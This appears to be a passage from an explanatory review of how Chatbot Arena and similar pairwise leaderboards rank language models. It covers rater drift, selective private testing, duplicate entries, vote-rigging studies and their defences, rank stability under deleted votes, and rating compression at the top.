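Individual voters may disagree even more, but this is harder to measure. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, but 0.43 with online Elo. Since both figures come from the same votes, much of the apparent disagreement must come from the calculation method. One person's votes cover few of the possible pairs of models, so a Bradley-Terry fit to them can be very unstable. The 0.04 is therefore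 weak evidence that the average user shares no preferences with the crowd.

The French government runs a voting platform for language models. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper that describes it, states that the prompts, the user population and people's choice to take part influence the votes. It calls the resulting ranks "indicative rather than definitive".

### am-ELO

An ordinary fit gives every rater's vote the same weight. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, instead estimate an ability for each rater together with the models' scores. For a rater with ability θ,

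log-odds of choosing A over B = θ × (A's score − B's score)

If a rater of typical ability chooses the better model 60% of the time, one with twice that ability chooses it 69% of the time. A rater with an ability of zero votes at random, and one with a negative ability tends to choose the lower-rated model. The method requires all the abilities to add up to 1. Otherwise, flipping the sign of every score and every ability would fit the votes equally well, and the ranking could be reversed.

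Liu and colleagues tested am-ELO on Arena votes from April to June 2023. They kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 raters, 20 models and 4,321 votes. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. Online Elo scored 0.749, a batch fit without rater abilities 0.750, and am-ELO 0.758. The gain is small, about the same size as the reported margins of error (nearly 0.007).

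am-ELO did much better in simulations where the team corrupted some raters' votes by reversing them, turning them into ties or changing them at random. Turning every corrupted vote into a tie hardly affected any method's ranking. In the other cases, am-ELO's rankings were about 30% as inconsistent as those from the other methods. It also identified the corrupted raters with at least 90% accuracy.

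These results support am-ELO as a way to find careless or hostile raters, but not as a way to correct for drift. The method gives each rater one ability score for the whole period, so it can't represent someone whose standards change. The score measures agreement with the overall ranking, so an expert who notices errors that most people miss could get a low or negative score, and Liu and colleagues propose filtering out raters with such scores. Most visitors also vote too rarely for a reliable estimate. A larger set of Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 averaged only about three per voter.

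### What voters expect

Even the same voter can become harder to please. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed that larger set, which contains 1,260,967 votes comparing fixed versions of models. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, from an average base of 17.1%. Among the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

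Harder prompts appear to explain only part of this rise, which was still 1.63 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject and difficulty. On easy English prompts it was 1.30. Turnover among voters does not appear to fully explain it either, because individuals who voted over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher in their first recorded vote.

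Rising expectations are the most natural explanation, though the study can't prove that better AI raised them. The data contain no prompt text and identify voters only by network address. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly over the period, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily. Across the platform, people marked both answers as bad in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had improved greatly.

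Rankings were less affected than these absolute verdicts. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and that share showed no trend over the year. It had fallen by several points during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

The gaps between ratings can still shrink. In 2024 the share of decisive votes on a given pair fell by about 14 percentage points. Suppose it fell from 70% to 56%, and the stronger model won two-thirds of the decisive votes throughout. If "both are bad" counts as a tie, as it does in the ratings Chen and colleagues calculated, the stronger model's expected score drops from 61.7% to 59.3%. Its lead shrinks from 83 rating points to 66, even though the models are the same and decisive votes still split the same way.

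Models with fixed versions can be used to correct the absolute verdicts. For each of 18 such models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted the drift from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Which models remain available

Removing old models weakens the links between ratings from different periods. Companies shut models down, and Arena has stopped showing some without announcing it. In the coding example, suppose B is removed while 20% of prompts are about coding, and A then collects as many votes again after that share rises to 50%. B keeps its rating of 1400. A's combined votes give it 1398, so B still ranks higher, although A would be 38 points ahead on the current prompts.

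*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models over 2,000 contests, in which the prompts gradually shifted from one type of task to another. When all four models took part throughout, the ranking reflected their results on the whole mix. When one model left halfway, the ranking of all four changed. The models had sharply different strengths on the two tasks; for example, one beat the departing model 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The simulation therefore shows that a model's departure can distort the ranking, but not how large the effect is on Arena.

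Arena gives extra weight to votes from rare pairings, but this can't show how a retired model would perform on today's prompts.

### Replacing a judge model

If a leaderboard uses a judge model, replacing the judge changes every rater at once. Suppose the old judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, which puts A 70 points ahead, and the new one prefers A 45% of the time, which puts B 35 points ahead. A fit that combines their votes gives a gap between the two, which matches neither judge's preferences. Models that enter after the change are also rated by a different judge from the one that rated most of the older models.

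A change of judge is easier to correct for than drift among human voters. If the operator has kept the answers, the new judge can assess them all again, whereas nobody can ask the Arena voters of 2023 to judge this year's models. If both judges assess the same answers, the operator can also measure how much of a change in rating comes from the judge. But if the old judge was available only through a company's service and has been withdrawn, no one can add new models to the old scale.

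In October 2026, Arena made a related change to a score for how reliably AI agents use the command line, though this score isn't a pairwise rating. Arena replaced rules for detecting failed commands with a judge model and changed the score's formula at the same time. Many models' positions shifted, but we can't tell from this how much the judge alone mattered. Arena said it would publish earlier scores recalculated by the new method.

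### Arena scores as a trend line

Arena treats its scores as a record of progress. In the post that released its leaderboard history, Arena points out that the average score of the top five text models has risen from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Forecasters have also fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models:

predicted score = 159.42 × release date in years − 321,514.88

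The slope is about 159 points a year. Taken at face value, this means a leading model has an expected score of 71%, or odds of 2.5 to 1, against a leading model from a year earlier. Arena could check this by having the two compete on the same prompts in the same month.

The claim becomes weaker over longer periods. A gap of 500 points implies an expected score of about 95%, but few votes compare the leaders of 2023 directly with those of 2026. The prediction depends on a chain of intermediate models and assumes that log-odds add along it, even though prompts, voters and expectations change at every link. The historical scores are also the ones Arena published at the time, so a line through them combines changes in the models with changes in the method.

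Ratings can also rise steadily while ability grows unevenly. An improvement of any size adds points only if voters can detect it, and even a small one can add many points if nearly every voter notices it.

The line is hard to interpret because its errors have several possible explanations. It predicts 1406 for GPT-5, released in August 2025, but one version of the model scored 1442. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1455, 71 points above the line's prediction. The scores could be higher than predicted because these models reason before answering, their answers are more persuasive, Arena changed its method, or the line was fitted to too few models.

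By late 2026 the line was predicting scores that were too high instead of too low. It predicts about 1,612 for a leading model released in late November, but the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November was 1,527. Slower AI progress could explain this, but rating gaps would also shrink if voters could no longer tell the best answers apart or declared more ties. To separate these explanations, Arena would need to keep a set of unchanged models in regular competition and give them a fixed set of prompts alongside new ones.

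## How far can selective entry and strategic voting move a rank?

A developer that tests ten equally good variants of a model on Arena and publishes only the highest scorer can expect to gain roughly 10 to 17 points from luck alone. The gain is larger if the variants differ in quality. Extra copies of a model and strategically cast votes can have a larger effect. In experiments on simulated or recorded votes, rather than on a live leaderboard, they moved some models by 15 to 20 places.

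### Private tests before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made most of the charges about selective entry. Many of its authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. Between January and March 2025, the team collected 5,864 contests from the site, asked the anonymous models who had made them, and counted the unreleased ones. It attributed 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found another 16 from Meta on the vision leaderboard. It found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and the team couldn't identify the makers of 14 models.

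*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta made one model public after its 27 tests. That model, the customised version of Llama 4 Maverick, entered the leaderboard in second place.

Arena has been accused of letting a few favoured companies see their results privately, drop the weak variants and publish the strongest. Arena responds that any provider can submit as many variants as the system has room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It adds that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The Cohere team says it entered its private variants to measure the benefit of private testing, which Cohere had never used before.

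The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. Arena points to rules from March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024), which restricted the public leaderboard to models that other people can use. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the older wording left this unclear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later stated it. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

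### The best of ten equal variants

Ten equally good variants will get different scores by chance, and the one that scores highest will usually have been lucky. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average, or about 15 points if the standard error is 10 points.

For a model that faces opponents of similar strength, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the standard error in Elo points as approximately

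347 / √(number of votes)

The table applies this formula to different numbers of equal variants.

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Going from 10 variants to 50 raises the top rating less than going from one to 10, because each new variant has to beat a rating that luck has already inflated.

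The excess shrinks as the published model collects new votes, which are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. If the winner has an excess of 15 points after 1,200 votes, another 1,200 should cut it to about 7.5, and 10,800 new votes in total should cut it to 1.5. Dropping the pre-release votes from the fit would remove the excess immediately.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains. Its summary box says testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points for twenty variants. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, since twenty variants should gain more than ten. For ten variants to gain 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. For twenty to gain 50, they would need about 27. Noise after 3,000 votes produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so the rest must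 come from real differences between the variants, and the size of those differences was an assumption of the simulation.

Arena makes the same objection, calling the spread arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 for that case, and the appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 18, using an approximation that overestimates the gain. So the two sides nearly agree on how many points luck can add, but they disagree about how much variants differ and whether choosing the best one is unfair.

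### When the variants really differ

Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and noise has a standard deviation of 10. The top scorer will appear about 34 points better than the average variant. About 7 of those points are luck, and the rest are a real advantage with Arena's voters that new votes won't remove. Luck adds less than the 15 points it would add among equal variants, because the top scorer tends to be a better model.

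Arena therefore argues that private testing mostly helps developers find their best model, which is what a benchmark should do. That is a good defence of the published score as a measure of the published model, but a weaker defence of comparisons between companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes another simulation in which a company whose models were worse on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted only one. A variant chosen because Arena's voters like it may also owe part of its advantage to style.

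The Cohere team entered two identical copies of a small vision model on the real Arena site. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so Arena is right that the 17-point difference is within ordinary error. Two identical models with that margin would differ by about 12 points on average. The experiment still shows that a chance difference can separate identical models by several places when a leaderboard gives each model a unique rank.

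Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. This 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, though the intervals overlap slightly. The team considered both versions candidates for release, so a developer without access to Arena's votes could easily have chosen the weaker one.

### What Arena changed

In its response, Arena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the published model's score as provisional until that model collected 2,000 new votes. Under the policy it updated on 30 April 2026, Arena marks any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and release the score.

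*The Leaderboard Illusion* had gone further, recommending that Arena publish every private result and limit each provider to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the results of unreleased models still go only to the provider, who can withdraw a model during testing. Arena allows multiple variants within the system's capacity and sets no fixed limit. The new labels warn readers about luck, but companies can still choose which variant to publish.

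### Votes and prompts as training data

Each contest also gives a developer information about what Arena's users ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. It estimates that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, though often under a restrictive licence, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

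Arena objected to an 8.8% figure for open models, saying the correct share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the two open categories in *The Leaderboard Illusion* add up to 38.6%.

Some models also appear in far more contests than others. In the team's daily samples, one Google model and one OpenAI model each reached 34% of a day's contests, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. These are maximums from 100 to about 200 contests a day, so they exaggerate typical rates, especially for companies with many models. But chance can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference. Arena says it deliberately shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give users a better experience. Private variants also bring a company more data. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

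The team tested whether such data helps by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. A judge model, GPT-4o, compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
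| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain that the paper reports. It equals about 200 Elo points against this one opponent. Arena correctly replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. However, ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's.

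The team interprets the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a sign that the model had overfitted to Arena. Another possible explanation is that Arena conversations are good training for answering open-ended requests, a skill that MMLU doesn't measure. A test on open-ended prompts from outside Arena would help distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the benefit could also come from people repeating prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

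### Removed models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also accuses Arena of removing models without telling anyone. Of 243 public models, 205 averaged ten or fewer contests over seven weeks in early 2025, but Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The removal rate was 80% for proprietary models, 88% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source ones.

These differences are modest compared with the overall rate, and may be partly because Arena favours models near the top. The lack of notice is the stronger complaint. Arena agreed to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones.

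### An extra copy is an extra lottery ticket

A company that can enter the same model several times can benefit from luck even if every score is published. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They assume that there is no private testing and that every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Copies can also distort ratings when votes don't follow Bradley-Terry, so the second assumption isolates the effect of having a limited number of votes.

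In the simplest case, ten companies each enter one equally good model, and each company has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one company enters ten copies of its model instead, it has 10 of the 19 entries and its chance rises to 53%. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, because each copy gets its own votes and so its own chance to get lucky.

A copy also becomes a new opponent for every other model, which can slightly raise or lower the original's chances. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. Under those conditions, a company gains by adding a copy of any model that has a realistic chance of winning a ranking the company cares about, provided the company isn't already certain to win it. That ranking might cover only open-weight models, or only cheap ones.

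The team estimated the effect on Arena by treating the published scores from 1 January 2026 as true and simulating new votes. One extra copy raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were largest on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained most, because a few points gained by chance were enough to pass several others. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

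### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which makes each company rank its own models. The leaderboard fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual, then lowers a model's score if it exceeds the score of any model the company ranked higher.

For example, a company might enter two identical copies of a model and rank copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1480 and copy 2 scores 1500, the rule lowers copy 2 to 1480. If the scores are reversed, both stand and the company's best score is 1500. Either way, its best score is the one copy 1 earned. Since the company has to choose copy 1 without knowing which copy will be lucky, the second copy doesn't help, even if the leaderboard's operators can't tell that the models are copies.

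In the simulations, the average gain from copying fell to about zero, though a few models still rose by up to two places because the copies changed the competition. The rule also made the overall ranking more accurate, because companies supplied the correct order of their own models. The ranking was still more accurate when companies made moderate errors in that order, but not when the errors were large.

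A company might still have a reason to misreport the order of its models. Suppose it has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could lead the open-weight ranking. If it places the closed model first and that model gets an unluckily low score, the rule lowers the open-weight model's score too. Applying the rule separately within each ranking removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in different orders on different rankings. Another version ignores the company's order when the votes clearly separate two models, which prevents an incorrect order from causing lasting errors.

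The rule is less effective if companies can enter copies one at a time. A company could wait for the first copy's score, then enter another and rank it above the first. Because the rule never lowers a company's top-ranked model, the company can repeat this until a copy scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem open, and it matters in practice because models arrive on Arena continuously.

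### Votes, prompts and added entries

People outside a company can also try to change a ranking. Early studies of vote rigging, by Wenting Zhao and colleagues and by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, considered an attacker who works out which answer comes from a favoured model and votes for it. In 2025, Rui Min and colleagues extended the attack to contests in which the favoured model doesn't appear. A vote against a close rival can help almost as much as a vote for the favoured model, because a Bradley-Terry ranking depends on how every model does against all the others.

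Fleisig and colleagues compared several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They allowed an attacker to add up to 10,000 votes or ten copies of existing models.

| Method | Limit | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes, choosing the most helpful vote each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic votes, following a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
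| Prompts that suit the favoured model | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies of other models | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | Both limits | 45 places |

The prompt method works even with sincere votes. If a model is unusually good in one language, an attacker can raise its rank by asking many questions in that language. One model rose from 33rd to 18th this way. The copies add opponents that the favourite beats more easily than its rivals do, and they moved one model from 19th to 4th.

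These are the largest rises, and most models moved much less. Copies typically raised a model by one to seven places. The rise of 45 places was extreme even for the combined method, which moved only nine of the 55 models by more than ten places. Strategic voting had a broader effect, moving 23 models by more than ten places when each vote was chosen to help the most. For many models, a rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total.

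An attacker who votes strategically also has to know which models wrote the answers. The main results are for an attacker who always identifies the models correctly. In a separate test, Fleisig and colleagues identified most open-weight models with more than 80% precision when they acted only on their most confident guesses. For proprietary models, precision was 40% to 50%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so an attack in favour of a proprietary model would waste many votes.

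The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, at least up to twice the original size. If that pattern continues, adding 10% to the votes on Arena's main text leaderboard of November 2026 would take about 920,000 votes, and adding 2% would take about 185,000, either of which would be hard to hide. Specialised leaderboards with about 100,000 votes are much easier targets.

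### Defences

Arena filters out odd voting patterns, tries to detect bots, and limits votes from each network address. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also making voters log in and looking for people whose votes consistently help one model even when it isn't in the contest. They would stop users from skipping many contests, because skipping lets an attacker concentrate on the favoured model. A group that spreads its strategic votes over many accounts would still be hard to catch.

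Filters for dishonest votes can't stop someone from flooding a leaderboard with favourable prompts, because the votes on them are sincere. A better defence is to group similar prompts and limit how much each group counts. The operator then has to decide how much weight each language or subject deserves, and that choice affects the ranking even when nobody is attacking it.

The simplest defence against added copies is to refuse many similar entries at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the fit that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The change follows a voting rule used in Nauru, where a voter's first choice gets one point, the second gets half a point and the third gets a third of a point. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, in which points fall by equal steps, and researchers have documented candidates and voters exploiting it there. The same tactics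 seem much less effective in Nauru.

On the Arena data, a partial version of this weighting reduced the largest gain through copies from 15 places to 8. The average of each model's best possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change prevented extreme jumps without making small ones rarer. With the full weighting, the average rose to 4.39 places and the largest gain was 12.

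## What happens to ratings at the top of the scale?

The order at the top of a leaderboard can change without anyone trying to change it, because the best models' ratings are so close together. On 22 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 scored 1504, 1502 and 1502 on Arena's main text leaderboard. The three versions may be about equally good at everyday chat, most requests may be so easy that all three answer them well and tie, or the later versions may be better in ways that voters don't notice.

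People use the word "saturation" when models are nearly equal, when requests are too easy to tell them apart, and when raters miss differences between answers. Each of these pushes ratings together. More votes can separate nearly equal models, but they don't make easy requests harder or help raters see what they miss.

### How many votes a small gap takes

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. The table shows how many decisive votes (votes that aren't ties) between two models are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level.

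| Rating gap | Better model's win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 100 |
| 50 points | 57% | 380 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 38,000 |
| 1 point | 50.1% | 950,000 |

The figure of 5,000 contests given earlier for a ten-point gap offers only about an even chance of detecting it.

Arena rarely has this many votes between the same two models. Hays and colleagues put the typical number at tens to hundreds per pair. The ratings therefore depend mostly on votes against shared opponents. Detecting a ten-point gap from those votes takes about 19,000 decisive votes for each model, even if the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly.

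According to Hays and colleagues, Arena's first-ranked model in March 2026 had a 58% win rate against the twentieth, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 56 points. In a late-2026 table from Arena, the gap was 39 points, for an expected score of 56%. The first model had 1526 ± 10 points, the second 1522 ± 5, and the twentieth 1487 ± 4. The first two could each rank anywhere from first to third, the third from first to eighth, and the twentieth from 11th to 32nd.

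The drop from 56 points to 39 isn't good evidence that the top models have converged, because the two lists contain different models and Arena changed which votes it counts in between. Ratings are also most uncertain for some of the models people most want to compare, because new models have few votes. The leader had 4,273 votes, while the sixth-placed model had 84,375 and a margin of error of 3 points.

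### When two votes change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the top model. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the ratings to check the result.

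Deleting two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both previews of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the deleted votes were losses by one of them to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect because, when a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss counts 19 times as much as a win. Deleting three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

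*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to votes that someone adds or reverses. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the leader. MT-Bench appears twice because one set of votes came from human experts and the other from a judge model.

| Dataset | Total votes or games | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
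|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, judge model | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | – | – |
| MT-Bench, experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| MT-Bench, judge model | 2,400 | 40 | – | – |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

Both teams confirmed their changes by refitting the ratings, but neither search is certain to find the smallest possible set of deletions. That may explain why one team needed 18 on WebDev Arena and the other 179. The basketball result shows that the problem also occurs outside AI.

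A ranking can be reliable even if deleting a small percentage of votes would change it. If two models meet 10,000 times, a lead of about 200 wins is just large enough to be statistically significant, and deleting 2% of the votes can erase it. With a million votes, the equivalent lead is about 2,000 wins, or 0.2%. The share of votes needed to erase a barely significant lead therefore shrinks as the dataset grows. The number of deleted votes is more informative than the percentage, since a lead that depends on two votes is practically a tie.

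Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, which requires the lower-ranked model to move far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlap. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Arena, meeting this test took 19 deletions, while swapping their order took two. Across the datasets, the stricter test took on average about 13 times as many changes as a swap.

These are worst cases, because the teams chose the votes for their effect. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models in the Arena data, and the same number of random changes had almost no effect. Removing one influential model along with all its votes, 6.2% of the total, had a much larger effect, moving 28 other models, one of them by ten places.

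### When contests end level

This problem is worse for chess engines. The strongest engines draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position. Testers therefore often start games from unbalanced openings, which give one side a large advantage, and have each engine play both sides.

Suppose that from the normal starting position, the better of two engines wins 1.5% of games, loses 0.5% and draws the rest. It scores 50.5%, which is a lead of about 3 Elo points. From an unbalanced opening, the better engine might win 60% of its games as White and the weaker engine 50%, with every other game drawn. The better engine then scores 80% as White and 25% as Black, for an average of 52.5%, and its lead grows to 17 points. Detecting which engine is better takes about half as many games as it does from the normal position. The rating gap therefore depends on the starting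 positions as well as on the engines.

If easy prompts lead to more ties, they shrink rating gaps in the same way as the growing share of "both are bad" votes. A gap that would be 100 points without ties falls to 64 if 35% of votes are ties and to 39 if 60% are.

Most contests at the top of Arena don't end in a tie, however. Arena publishes a table that excludes ties, in which the top two models have about 23% and 24% fewer votes than in the full table. For an older Anthropic model with 194,909 votes, the reduction is 32%. The share of ties may be lower at the top partly because the votes Arena has collected from ordinary chats since May 2026 never include ties.

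Leaving out ties widens the gap between the first and twentieth models from 39 points to 49. But it also widens the intervals, from 5 points to 7 for the second model, so the top two models can still rank anywhere from first to third.

Whether a tie should pull two ratings together depends on what voters mean by it. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that ties reflect the prompt more than the models. They used three sets of votes, covering text, web search and images, in which 30% to 40% of contests were ties. They went through each set in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them.

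Skipping the updates after ties improved the predictions, even though the test still included ties. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill to 3.0% for Elo. The largest gain was for Elo on image questions, where accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data. However, the gains were mostly small, and the experiments used ratings updated one vote at a time, not the batch fit that Arena uses.

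The team then had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The most subjective prompts led to fewer ties, and the other levels made little difference. The gap between the models' ratings hardly mattered. In the tenth of contests with the largest gaps, ties were only 4% to 11% less likely.

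A tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good. It may be better evidence that their answers are alike, since Bakshi and colleagues found more ties between versions of the same model than between unrelated models. Prompt difficulty explains only some ties, because most prompts are neither extremely easy nor completely objective.

### Differences that raters miss

Suppose model A gives the better answer to 80% of prompts and model B to the other 20%. If raters notice the difference only some of the time and guess otherwise, then

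A's observed win rate = 50% + share noticed × (80% − 50%)

| Share of differences noticed | A's observed win rate | Rating gap | Decisive votes needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 241 points | 20 |
| 50% | 65% | 108 points | 85 |
| 25% | 57.5% | 53 points | 350 |
| 10% | 53% | 21 points | 2,200 |

More votes from the same raters measure the smaller gap more precisely but don't recover the original gap. If raters declare a tie whenever they see no difference, leaving out ties restores the 80% win rate. If they guess, the votes look the same as votes between two models that really are close. If they choose by style instead, the gap can shrink further or reverse.

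As models improve, their remaining errors may be harder to spot, so raters may notice a smaller share of them. This could compress ratings, particularly at the top of the scale. An improvement that would once have added 100 points might add only 20, which would be a serious problem for claims that a model exceeds human ability.

It is hard to say how often voters miss errors, because Arena votes aren't checked against correct answers. Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations, which suggests that the public misses some kinds of error, but this doesn't show how often people miss errors in answers from today's best models.

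Agreement between experts gives a rough upper limit on how often they make random mistakes. On SciArena, a second expert agreed with the original vote 82% of the time. If each expert's mistakes were independent and equally common, each would choose the better answer about 90% of the time. In the example above, a 10% error rate would reduce the gap from 241 points to 182. But if both experts miss the same error, they can agree on the wrong answer, so their true accuracy could be much lower.

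Comparing human voters with judge models shows how much the size of a gap depends on the rater. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight judge models score answers from 55 models in Arena contests. Each judge gave every answer marks out of 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity. The two models' average marks typically differed by about 0.6 when both models were in the top quarter of the human ranking, and by about 1.5 when one was in the top quarter and the other in the bottom quarter.

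The usual fit discards this information, because it counts a win by 9 to 8 the same as a win by 8 to 2. A judge that reliably favours slightly better answers can therefore turn a small difference in quality into a large rating gap. Kargi and Salinas found this effect when they compared judges' ratings with ratings from human votes. The judges mostly ranked the models in a similar order, but they tended to rate strong models too high and weak models too low. The average error was 28 to 63 points, depending on the judge.

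The judges may have noticed differences that people missed, or they may have consistently applied preferences that people don't share. When a judge and a human voter both picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time, but that rate doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

### Harder prompts and expert raters

The top models may look alike mainly because people ask them easy questions. Suppose one model never makes a mistake and another fails on 10% of prompts. If raters notice every failure and split their votes evenly on the other prompts, the perfect model wins 55% of votes and leads by 35 points. On harder prompts, where the other model fails 40% of the time, the perfect model wins 70% and leads by 147 points.

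*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) presented a separate ranking for more complex and demanding requests. That year, using this ranking moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth place to second.

By late 2026 Arena's category for hard English prompts no longer spread out the top models. The first model had 1544 points and the twentieth had 1511, a gap of 33 points compared with 39 on the main leaderboard. The leader's score came from only 1,022 votes and had a margin of error of 19 points, so its rank could be anywhere from first to 13th. More votes would narrow that range, but there is no reason to expect them to widen the gap. The category's scale wasn't clearly wider lower down either. An older Llama 3 model from Meta was 234 points behind the leader on hard English prompts and 249 behind on the main leaderboard.

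Software questions don't separate the leaders well either. On 22 November, the top model in Arena's software and IT ranking led by one point.

A possible explanation is that harder prompts are also harder to judge. Arena's hard prompts are still judged by whoever happens to be voting. Suppose a model fails on 40% of prompts, its rival never fails, and votes split evenly when raters notice no failure. If raters notice only a quarter of the failures, the rival wins 55% of votes, the same as if the model failed on 10% of prompts and raters noticed every failure.

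Expert raters may restore more of the separation between models. On SciArena, where the raters are researchers, OpenAI's o3 was 307 points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick, which implies an expected score of 85%. On Arena's late-2026 tables, o3 led by about 105 points overall and 99 on hard English prompts, which implies expected scores of about 65% and 64%. The researchers' expertise may explain some of this difference. But SciArena also asks for cited answers about scientific papers, a task that might suit o3 especially well, and neither model is close to the top of Arena today.

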